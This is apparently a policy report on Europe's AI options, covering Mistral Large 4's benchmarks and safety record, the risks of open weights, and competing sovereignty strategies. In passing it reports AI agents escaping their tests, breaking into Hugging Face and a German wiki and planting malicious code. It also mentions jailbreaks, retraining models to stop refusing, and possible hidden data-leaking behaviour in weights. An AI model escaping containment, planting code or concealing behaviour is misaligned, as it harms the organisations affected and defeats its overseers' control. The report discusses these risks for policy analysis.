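Data centres make Europe less dependent only if it has good models to run in them. The European company closest to the frontier is Mistral, which released its strongest model so far, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Large 4 roughly matches the best Chinese open-weight models at coding, but in general ability it is at least six months behind the leading American models. There is no good evidence that a European model would be safer, though supporters of European AI often assume it would be.

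### Mistral Large 4

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, notes that the company has struggled to keep pace with American developers. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback.

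The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each word fragment, which makes it cheaper to run. The computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, so a hospital that wants its own copy needs a server with roughly eight of the largest AI processors.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). That made it the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. But open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored higher, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open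 models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

In late October Artificial Analysis changed the index so that 60% of its tests are private or have secret answers. On the new version the preview fell to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points. Their developers may have trained them on material too similar to the public tests, which would have inflated their older scores. The new tests may also be harder for weaker models.

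*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) cites a comparison of 23 models in which the finished Large 4 ranks tenth, with a score of 26. Mistral had spent the three extra weeks mainly on coding and security, which may be why the general score hardly moved.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on a related index and finds when a public proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

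Raschka doesn't say how far Mistral is behind, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind proprietary models when Moonshot published it in July, so those models had reached its level by the end of April. In October, Mistral's Large 4 scored below an open Moonshot model, presumably Kimi K3, so Large 4 was at least six months behind when Mistral published the weights. This estimate mixes two indexes and ignores the stronger models that American companies have not released.

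Mistral is much closer in coding. Mistral published these comparisons with Chinese open-weight models:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |

FrontierCode measures whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through typed commands, and the Cyber Index covers finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws. Large 4 narrowly leads both coding tests.

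Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was also the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score higher on Mistral's own chart. The American models are well ahead of all three in coding. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, and in a blind comparison commissioned by Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78% of cases.

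Large 4 holds one record, scoring 82% on a test in which a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability and then repair it. Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result partly measures willingness. That willingness is still useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

### Mistral's money and its American suppliers

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. That is less than a sixth of the number in Europe's most powerful public AI supercomputer. A European company can therefore build a model about six months behind the frontier without waiting for a gigafactory. Staying at the frontier is harder, because American competitors can run many more experiments at once.

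Mistral raised €3 billion in September from investors including Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, 商傳媒 reports. The Dutch machine maker ASML had invested €1.3 billion a year earlier. These are large sums for a European start-up, but the Commission thinks frontier AI would cost hundreds of billions of euros. If it cost €200 billion, the September round would cover less than 2%.

Some of Mistral's investors are American, including Nvidia, which also makes the chips Mistral uses. For customers worried about supply risk, Mistral offers a European service that it runs itself under European law, without other digital service providers. But Mistral still depends on new American chips for its next model.

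### Aleph Alpha and the public projects

Germany's contender was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, although much of this was research money and future orders rather than investment in the company. In 2024 it stopped competing to train the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers. The model it published that August had only 7 billion parameters. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a European language model was not enough to build a business on.

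His explanation is convincing. A German ministry could rent a better American model for less than it cost Aleph Alpha to train a worse one, and before June 2026 few customers would pay extra for protection against a cut-off. The case also shows that a European supplier can leave the market for commercial reasons, with no foreign government involved, so an organisation that buys European for continuity still needs a fallback.

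Public projects do not depend on customers in the same way. OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Its budget is about €37 million, of which the EU pays a little over half. Mistral raised 80 times the EU's share in September. One partner, the Finnish company Silo AI, belongs to the American chipmaker AMD.

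Apertus is a Swiss model, so it comes from outside the EU. The technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages.

The developers of Apertus also published the training data and the code, which is unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 other notable open releases and found that none supplied all the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. With Apertus, a public authority can check for itself what went into the model.

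Both projects were meant to train specialists and produce models that researchers can study, not to compete with Claude or GPT. The models may also serve speakers of Latvian or Maltese, whom commercial developers have less reason to care about. There is little public evidence of how many organisations rely on them, and download counts are a poor measure of regular use. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, offers Apertus to business customers.

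### Whether European models are safer

The break-ins of 2026 would support building European models if European developers had a better safety record. The fullest comparison does not suggest that they do. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Mistral came last:

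| Developer | Home country | Score out of 4.3 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
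| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangers it will test for, the results that would worry it and what it would then do. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Mistral had not published one by June 2026 and does not appear to have done so since.

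The graders also found that Mistral had reported no tests of whether Mistral Large 3, the model before Large 4, could help someone make biological weapons or attack computers. They wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some merit, since many of the indicators reward publishing documents, which a company might do well or badly regardless of how careful it is. Mistral was also one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Large 3 was far weaker than the American models, so it needed less testing.

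But that last defence no longer applies to Large 4, which Mistral promotes for its skill in cybersecurity. The index is out of date on this point because its evidence ends on 3 June.

For Large 4 there is at least a test of resistance to misuse. Mistral gave several open-weight models malicious hacking requests from three public collections and measured how often they refused:

| Model | Refused |
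|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

This is a good result, but the company selling the model produced it. The chart includes no leading closed models, so it doesn't show that Large 4 is safer than Claude or GPT, and it covers only hacking. There appear to be no public outside evaluations of Large 4's ability to help with biological weapons, or of how its agents behave when a test environment turns out to be connected to the internet. No break-ins by Mistral agents are publicly known, but Anthropic found its own cases only when it searched its records.

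A model's safety depends partly on the software around it. The industry group MLCommons rated an earlier Mistral model "Very Good" on a French-language safety test, but the version it tested included a filter that checked the model's answers (MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*). In August Mistral released its own filter, Shieldstral, which can check text and images against rules the customer writes (SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026)). A hospital can install such a filter alongside its copy of Large 4, but someone who wants to use the model for fraud will leave it out.

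### The code of practice and the 10^25 threshold

European developers do as well on formal commitments as most American developers and better than Chinese ones. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, several smaller European companies and large American developers, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. However, a signature is a promise, and there is no public assessment of whether Mistral keeps it better than OpenAI does.

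The code's safety chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, and Large 4 is probably one of them. Each of its 3,800 processors might have achieved about 10^15 operations a second in practice, and the training took about two months, or 5 million seconds:

3,800 × 10^15 × 5 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is twice the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Act exempts open-weight models from some of its rules, but CEPS notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. By a similar estimate, training Apertus took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold.

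The AI Office could therefore ask Mistral for the same test results and access that it can demand from OpenAI. Doing so, and publishing a summary, would be useful. Running identical tests on Large 4 and an American model of similar ability would be the most direct way to find out whether the European one is safer. It would also show American companies that the EU applies the rules to European companies too.

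European authorities can inspect a European developer more easily than an American one, and they may use that access to make its models safer, but nothing published so far suggests that they have.

### No one can switch off open weights, or recall them

Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for continuity, and that once a model's weights are public "it’s impossible to cut off access". He is right, and this is the strongest argument for Large 4.

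The same property makes mistakes permanent. If someone finds a jailbreak that gets Large 4 to write working attack code, Mistral can add a filter for every customer of its hosted service within hours. According to Maier, the company has already seen some misuse for hacking on that service and is adjusting its safeguards. A fix reaches downloaded copies only if users install a new version, and criminals will keep the old one. They may not need the jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The 97% refusal rate does not measure how hard this retraining would be.

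A ban would not get the weights back either. According to CEPS, Italy banned DeepSeek's chatbot app within 72 hours of its becoming popular in January 2025, but people could still download the model from Hugging Face. CEPS wants the EU to place legal duties on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, since most downloads pass through them. This would probably reduce casual misuse, but determined users would find copies elsewhere. Sites that can block dangerous models for Europeans could also block useful ones, and Washington will be better placed to ask Hugging Face to do so once Nvidia owns it.

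How much harm a release adds depends on what attackers can already get. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index and was available first, so publishing Large 4 probably gave criminals little new capability. This defence weakens as European models improve. If Mistral had published a model as capable as Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have gained capabilities they could not get elsewhere while thousands of flaws were still unfixed. A downloadable European model would be most valuable if it reached the frontier, but publishing it would then also be most dangerous.

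One compromise is to license the weights to selected institutions. A national cybersecurity agency could run a restricted model on its own machines, where no foreign order could cut off access, while everyone else waits for the flaws to be repaired. Mistral did something similar for three weeks in October, when it held back the weights while security companies and unnamed state authorities tested a version with fewer safeguards. It still gives that version only to vetted partners. But each additional licensed copy increases the risk that the weights will be stolen.

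Mistral's licence also restricts Europe's cloud companies. Anyone may run Large 4 for their own purposes, but a company needs a commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. A large hospital can therefore run its own copy, while a small one that rents the model from a local provider depends on that provider's agreement with Mistral.

### Chinese models as a fallback

The strongest open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once Europeans have downloaded them, are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is about three months closer to the frontier than the best American open-weight model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns its money. Reiners thinks Europeans may find such models irresistible, at a time when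 the EU has begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology more seriously.

Price is part of the appeal of open models. In September, Mozilla found one within two points of Claude Fable 5 on the older Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. But according to Nolan, a typical task cost over four times as much on the preview of Large 4 as on comparable open models, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the running cost the preview's biggest fault. The finished version is more economical, using 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3.

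The difference in price hardly matters for much ordinary work. Mistral charges $0.70 per million word fragments of input and $2.10 per million of output, so summarizing a patient's record of 10,000 fragments in 1,000 would cost less than one cent. Price matters much more for agents that work on software for hours.

The security concerns depend on how an organisation uses the model. DeepSeek's own app sends what people type to servers in China, but a downloaded DeepSeek model on a hospital's isolated computer sends nothing out. Stock warned Nolan that a developer could adjust a model so that it passes a company's secrets to outsiders. He sells a competing product, but the worry is reasonable, because nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by reading through a trillion parameters. Isolation deals with most of this risk, but it does not help if the model writes subtly insecure code that the hospital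 then installs on other machines. People therefore have to check the code, as they should with any model.

Weak safeguards are a separate problem, and Chinese models vary widely in how well they refuse malicious requests. CEPS cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that DeepSeek R1 was very easy to jailbreak. In Mistral's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only half of the malicious requests, but Kimi K3 did nearly as well as Large 4. A hospital whose own trained staff use the model for software maintenance can accept a low refusal rate, but one that lets the public chat with the model should choose a model that refuses more or add a filter.

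Chinese models could also become unavailable. Stock suggested that export controls might one day cover them. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it, which has reduced the threat from the American side. Existing copies will keep working whatever governments do, but they will fall further behind newer models each month.

A European public body that runs its own models therefore does not have to choose models from a single country. It could use Large 4 for coding and for work where a Chinese model would be politically unacceptable, and keep Kimi K3.1 Pro on an isolated machine for tasks that need more general ability. Amazon's Ergo would be another candidate, because an American order cannot remove a model already stored on a European server. The body should test any model on its own documents before relying on it, since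 the public scores changed so much when Artificial Analysis hid the answers.

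## Proposals for Europe: build, bargain, specialise or stay out of the race

Europe's best model is at least six months behind the leading American ones, and people who agree on that propose very different responses. Some want to bargain with Washington for access to American models, and others want Europe to specialise in AI for industry or stop chasing the frontier altogether. A few have worked out what building a frontier model would take. Much of the disagreement is about how much Europe loses by using a model that is a few months or a year old. If the loss is small, a fallback and good adoption are enough; otherwise, Europe needs either a dependable deal with Washington or a project costing about $500 billion.

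### Computing power as a bargaining chip

*Europe 2031* came out on 11 June, the day before the US order. It is a fictional account of the next five years by a group of AI experts, some affiliated with MIT and Google DeepMind. They assume that AI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but within years. Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing power and America has 80%. The experts think Europe's response is ten to a hundred times too small.

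In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. A freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos then sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock victims' files and demand money. Organisations that have already switched to weaker European models suffer most. In 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country and halves the share of American cloud computing available to most of Europe. By 2031 Washington is trying to take control of ASML.

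The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* argues that events have already overtaken this timeline, since Washington blocked Fable 5 three years before the scenario expected such limits. The comparison is loose, because the June order lasted 18 days and also cut off Americans, whereas the fictional rationing is deliberate and lasting. The scenario also depends on the United States and China banning open-weight frontier models, which, as Kaltheuner explains, rules out the obvious alternative to American models. Washington considered a ban this summer and decided against it.

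The main proposal is to build tens of gigawatts of AI data centres in Europe, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to their models. If much of the world's AI ran on European soil, the US government could not cut Europe off without endangering American companies' capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says that anyone would "think twice" about restricting a continent with half the world's computing power. While the Commission was preparing the Cloud and AI Development Act, RAND, an American research organisation, similarly advised it to pursue "strategic indispensability" instead of sovereignty at every layer.

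*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that the scenario contradicts itself by dramatising the horror of being America's vassal and then recommending more American infrastructure. Caudron adds that American companies remain subject to American surveillance and data laws wherever their servers are, so nobody can guarantee access.

He is right about the law, but Europe could have leverage without legal immunity. A European government could threaten to cut the power to American data centres on its territory in return, though few governments would do so while their own hospitals depended on those data centres. Hosting half the world's computing power might still deter Washington, but Europe would have to increase its share tenfold to reach that level.

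On safety, *Europe 2031* proposes a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which could demand more reliable models and mediate between Washington and Beijing. Its co-author Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, that the AI Act works only while American developers want European customers. If computing power becomes scarce, they could sell everything they have elsewhere and ignore Brussels. This forecast is a serious warning for anyone who relies on regulation alone, but in 2026 the developers have kept selling to Europeans and answering the AI Office's questions.

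### Guaranteed access without a European frontier model

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* also argues that Europe needs the best models, but without the scenario's fatalism. Its experts worked on it from May to early September, so they knew about both the June order and the break-ins. Its three aims are to secure access to frontier AI, build economic strength and keep people safe. The last includes protecting citizens from sudden shocks caused by AI and preparing public institutions for them.

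This is a better balance than in most writing on sovereignty, because it treats access and safety as separate problems.

To limit its scope, the strategy leaves out the military uses of AI and how to speed up its adoption, though it describes both as urgent. But adoption affects how much guaranteed access is worth, because if most European companies barely use the models they can already buy, the newest one will not help them much. The strategy also needs Washington's cooperation, and the Commission had not obtained even an informal guarantee by mid-October.

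### Trading factories for models

In his essay "Alliance Engine", Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes that Europe trade something the United States needs for access to American frontier models. America would build the models and Europe would supply the factories. Leicht had long been sceptical of "industrial AI", meaning AI used to design, make and maintain physical things. Caffarra (2026), who attacks the essay in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, says he now accepts that Europe has the data and expertise for industrial AI and lacks only frontier models.

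Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes a similar deal, in which Germany makes industrial components with American AI and gets access to the best models in return. He expects German politicians to find this easier to sell than a plan to build models, since the country would be doing what it already does well.

For the deal to work, European manufacturers would have to modernise, installing production lines full of sensors that a model could monitor and engineers could quickly rearrange. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, explains that otherwise the United States would rebuild the same capacity at home and Europe would lose its leverage. If the modernisation succeeded, American companies would rely on European parts as much as Europeans relied on American models. Leicht said this would create "some minimal mutual dependency".

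Such a dependency might deter a president who wanted to coerce Europe. It would offer less protection against a hasty order like the one in June, when officials apparently gave little thought to allies. Leicht himself wrote that weekend that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration".

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it unrealistic for countries outside the United States and China, including those in Europe, to seek much influence over how companies develop frontier AI. He advises safety campaigners there to work on safe deployment. That work is useful, but he gives up on influence too early. The AI Office has made OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions about their break-ins, though it has not yet shown that this changes how they run their tests.

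### Caffarra's objection

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks the trade would leave Europe worse off. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A factory that has built its processes around one American model has few alternatives. She expects contracts to offer little protection over time, because circumstances change and long-term promises are hard to enforce.

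The more it costs a customer to switch models, the more its current supplier can charge. Suppose a model saves a toolmaker €10 million a year, and a rival model that does the same work costs €2 million. If switching costs €1 million, the current supplier can charge about €3 million in the first year before the toolmaker has a reason to leave. If switching costs €8 million, the supplier can charge nearly €10 million, almost the whole saving.

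Companies do find it hard to switch AI models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced a model in a working system, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. These figures may understate the problem because they leave out companies that found switching too hard and kept their old model, but a few weeks of work is still far from permanent lock-in.

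Caffarra also doubts that companies' confidential information would stay local. To be useful throughout a factory, the model would need access to designs, trade secrets, prices and customers' contracts. She compares the proposal to Europe's experience with app stores, where millions of developers depend on two American companies to reach their customers, much more than those companies depend on any one developer.

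The comparison is weaker if several good models compete. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that most of the gains from AI may go to people who own factories, know their suppliers and have trusted brands, because a model is worth little without these. That could happen if the toolmaker can choose between Claude, GPT and a downloaded Chinese model. The dispute between Leicht and Caffarra is therefore partly about whether companies can choose between models. Governments can influence this, and could subsidise industrial AI only where the company keeps its own data and has tested a second model.

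### Caudron's case for leaving the race

Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, thinks Europe should stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on using AI well. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, a marvellous machine that does less for the city than cargo bikes, minibuses and trains. He argues that last year's model, which impressed people at the time, can still do most of what companies and governments want. Open-weight models can do much of this work without relying on an American server.

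His strategy is cheap and could start immediately. It would also have worked well in June, because a company running a downloaded model would have lost nothing.

Caudron thinks it is nonsense to fear that whoever wins the race will dominate everyone else. He argues that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. This is too confident, because countries have often started wars that damaged their own economies, and a government might use AI in ways that fall well short of overturning the world order. His argument also doesn't cover criminals, who don't care about the world order, or agents that act outside anyone's strategy, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

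Leaving the race would have the advantage of not adding another developer whose agents could escape. It would not reduce the risk from existing developers, so under Caudron's proposal Europe would still need the AI Act, good testers and fast repairs.

### A "CERN for AI" at $500 billion

People who want Europe to build a frontier model together often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, set out what such a project would need. He estimates about $500 billion over four years:

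| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million AI processors and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other ways to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including the shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
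| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Using foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his numbers might be off by a lot, but the scale is plausible because the Commission also speaks of hundreds of billions of euros. The project would need several times as many processors as all seven gigafactories at full size. According to the summary of his interview, each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would already bring the price to around $600 billion.

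Leicht's laboratory would look more like Airbus than CERN, despite its nickname. Governments would provide most of the money and own the company, but its founders would run it like an American AI developer. He thinks it could have a basic model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres opened, and a frontier model about two years after launch. The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own arrangements with Washington.

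The project would still need American chips. Leicht proposes that if Washington blocked them, the coalition should withhold things that American chipmakers need, such as ASML's machines. He calls this a "highly risky bet", and guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, gives a good reason to agree. Owning ASML has so far brought Europe more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. guywj thinks a coalition that pooled its advantages, including South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy, might do better, but nobody has seriously tried this.

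Leicht rejects cheaper versions, such as a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington blocks access to frontier models, a fast-follower is useless because it has nothing to copy, and if Washington doesn't, Europeans can buy the better model. This overlooks what happened in June, when Washington blocked two models for a few weeks. A slightly older European model would have been a good substitute for most users during that time. Leicht accepts that followers are useful where frontier capability doesn't matter, and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

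His budget has no separate item for safety testing or containing agents. Governments that owned the laboratory could insist on both, and on inspections, more easily than they could persuade OpenAI to accept them. But the laboratory would also be one more developer rushing to catch up, with agents that could escape and weights that could be stolen.

Publishing the results, as CERN does, would make this worse. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, Cyron and Jitsev want Europe's models to be open. Releasing them openly is safe only while they add little to what criminals can already download.

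Leicht himself does not expect cabinets to fund the project: "In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes. He wanted to show what sovereignty at the frontier would cost, so that governments would stop pretending that much smaller programmes could deliver it.

### The Commission's industrial AI blueprint

The Commission is leaning towards specialisation. In September its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity rather than chase American and Chinese models, according to Stanciuc's *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (2026). Von der Leyen told Parliament much the same that month, and made the case for using data from European manufacturing at a summit in Dublin on 13 November, as B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reports.

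Snabe delivered his blueprint on 30 November. The Commission had expected it in March but brought it forward because AI was advancing quickly, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026). EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists six priority sectors: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The blueprint has ten initiatives, each with a 2030 goal and steps for the next 12 months. They include AI for preventive health care, a stronger position in advanced chips and 15% of the world's computing capacity.

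The Commission's industrial AI initiatives appeared in November as a blueprint, which The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes as non-binding. The Commission says it will now review the recommendations. A week earlier, it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in critical technologies, as part of its draft Quantum Act.

The 15% target is much more ambitious than it sounds. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI capacity now, so it would have to triple its share. If the world's capacity tripled by 2030, Europe's would have to grow ninefold. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims only to triple Europe's data centre capacity over five to seven years. Setting the target as a share of the world total, as RAND had suggested, at least makes it clear how hard it would be to meet.

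Without waiting for the Commission, Airbus, ASML, Siemens and five other groups have presented their own industrial AI projects, including a joint chip developer, according to *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also considers physical and industrial AI the most realistic opportunity for countries outside the United States and China. But it warns that China is already strong there, and advises these countries to focus on products for which security and reliability matter more than price.

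Specialising still leaves European manufacturers to choose whose models run in their factories. If they build their robots around Claude or Gemini, the blueprint will increase supply risk, as Caffarra fears. Snabe sat on Google Cloud's advisory board before his appointment. *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* notes that the European Commission checked for conflicts of interest and that he suspended the advisory role for his mandate, which ends in March 2027. The advice may still be sound, but the Commission should ask for a tested replacement model in every project it funds.

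### Four questions for each strategy

The strategies differ most in cost and in how soon they would protect anyone:

| Strategy | Cost | Time needed | Protection against supply risk | Protection against model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Europe 2031*: huge computing capacity | Perhaps $1 trillion for 20 gigawatts, much of it private | Many years | Good if hosting really gives leverage | A coalition could demand safer models |
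| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*: guaranteed access | Far less than a frontier project | Depends on Washington | Good while Washington keeps its word | Treats protection from AI shocks as a separate aim |
| Leicht: factories for access | New production lines, paid for largely by industry | Years | May deter coercion, but not haste | Safer use, little influence on developers |
| Caffarra: keep alternatives to American models | European infrastructure and the work of staying able to switch | Can start now | Good for models already on European machines | Users have to add their own safeguards |
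| Caudron: leave the race | Mostly the ordinary cost of adopting AI | Can start now | Good with open-weight models | Adds no new developer, but restrains none |
| Joint laboratory | About $500 billion | About two years to a frontier model | Best for models, but still needs American chips | Owners could inspect it, but it adds a developer |
| Snabe: industrial AI | Depends on what the Commission adopts | First steps in a year, goals for 2030 | Depends on whose models factories use | Certification of models |

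The $1 trillion estimate for *Europe 2031* is based on Leicht's figure of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of chips and data centres, multiplied by 20 gigawatts, the least that "tens of gigawatts" can mean.

No strategy in the table would have kept OpenAI's agents off the German wiki, so whichever one they choose, Europeans have to press developers to act more safely. One inexpensive step is for governments to attract better AI experts by paying them almost what industry does, as Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends. A hundred specialists at €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year, compared with about $125 billion a year for Leicht's laboratory.

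Choosing the cheap strategies doesn't rule out the expensive ones. A ministry can install an open-weight model this winter while the Commission negotiates with Washington, and governments could still start a joint laboratory later. Waiting would make a laboratory more expensive, if Leicht is right, but governments would learn more about whether they need one before they spend $500 billion.

### How much depends on the newest model

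Caudron's claim is true of much office work. If a model already summarises a patient's record correctly, a more capable model adds little. A hospital could test this cheaply by giving staff summaries from this year's and last year's models without saying which is which.

It is less true for agents that work through long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time:

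0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 and 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

A difference between models that few people would notice in a single answer can therefore decide whether an agent is useful. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the true gap is often smaller. But Caudron is wrong to treat such differences as unimportant in general.

Having the newest model also matters more when you have a competitor. A hospital's patients are worse off if criminals have a model that is better at hacking, but not if another hospital has one that is better at summarising. Two companies racing to patent a drug are also competing in this way. *Europe 2031* and Leicht are most convincing on these cases, and in expecting the best models to speed up the development of the next ones, which would help the leaders extend their lead.

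The strategies also depend on different guesses about how Washington will behave. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, by Grimm and a colleague, argues that American control over models is no greater than the control over other software that Europeans have lived with for decades. It predicts that later restrictions will be more narrowly targeted, as American officials get better tools than export controls. Leicht sees an erratic presidency that no ally can rely on. The June order fits both views, because it was clumsy and short-lived but also came without warning.

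The choice between these proposals also depends heavily on whether developers keep releasing good open-weight models. The best one is now about three months behind the public frontier. While the gap stays that small, Caudron and Caffarra's proposal can give most Europeans nearly everything that a bargain with Washington would, at much lower risk. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, or the gap grew to two years, the case for a guaranteed deal or a joint laboratory would be much stronger. The Commission could measure the gap every few months on tasks that European hospitals, factories and security teams do.

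## Pacing the frontier and sharing safety work with allies

Europe could secure a reliable supply of AI and still be harmed by a dangerous model that somebody else built. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen proposed to reduce that danger by working with the leading developers and with friendly governments, starting with Canada and the United Kingdom. Few results were public by early December. Britain was already testing American models before their release, although it has no British-owned frontier developer.

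### Von der Leyen's change of aim

In 2025 von der Leyen presented European AI as a condition of independence, and a year later she spoke about the dangers of the models. Soares and Jahangir report that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and cited agents that had escaped from their tests and planted malicious code. She also said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow work on "self-recursive models", meaning models that help build their own successors.

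She said she would invite the main developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also said Europe would work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation, verification and early warning. Verification means checking that a developer has kept its promises, and early warning presumably means that a government that discovers a new danger tells the others.

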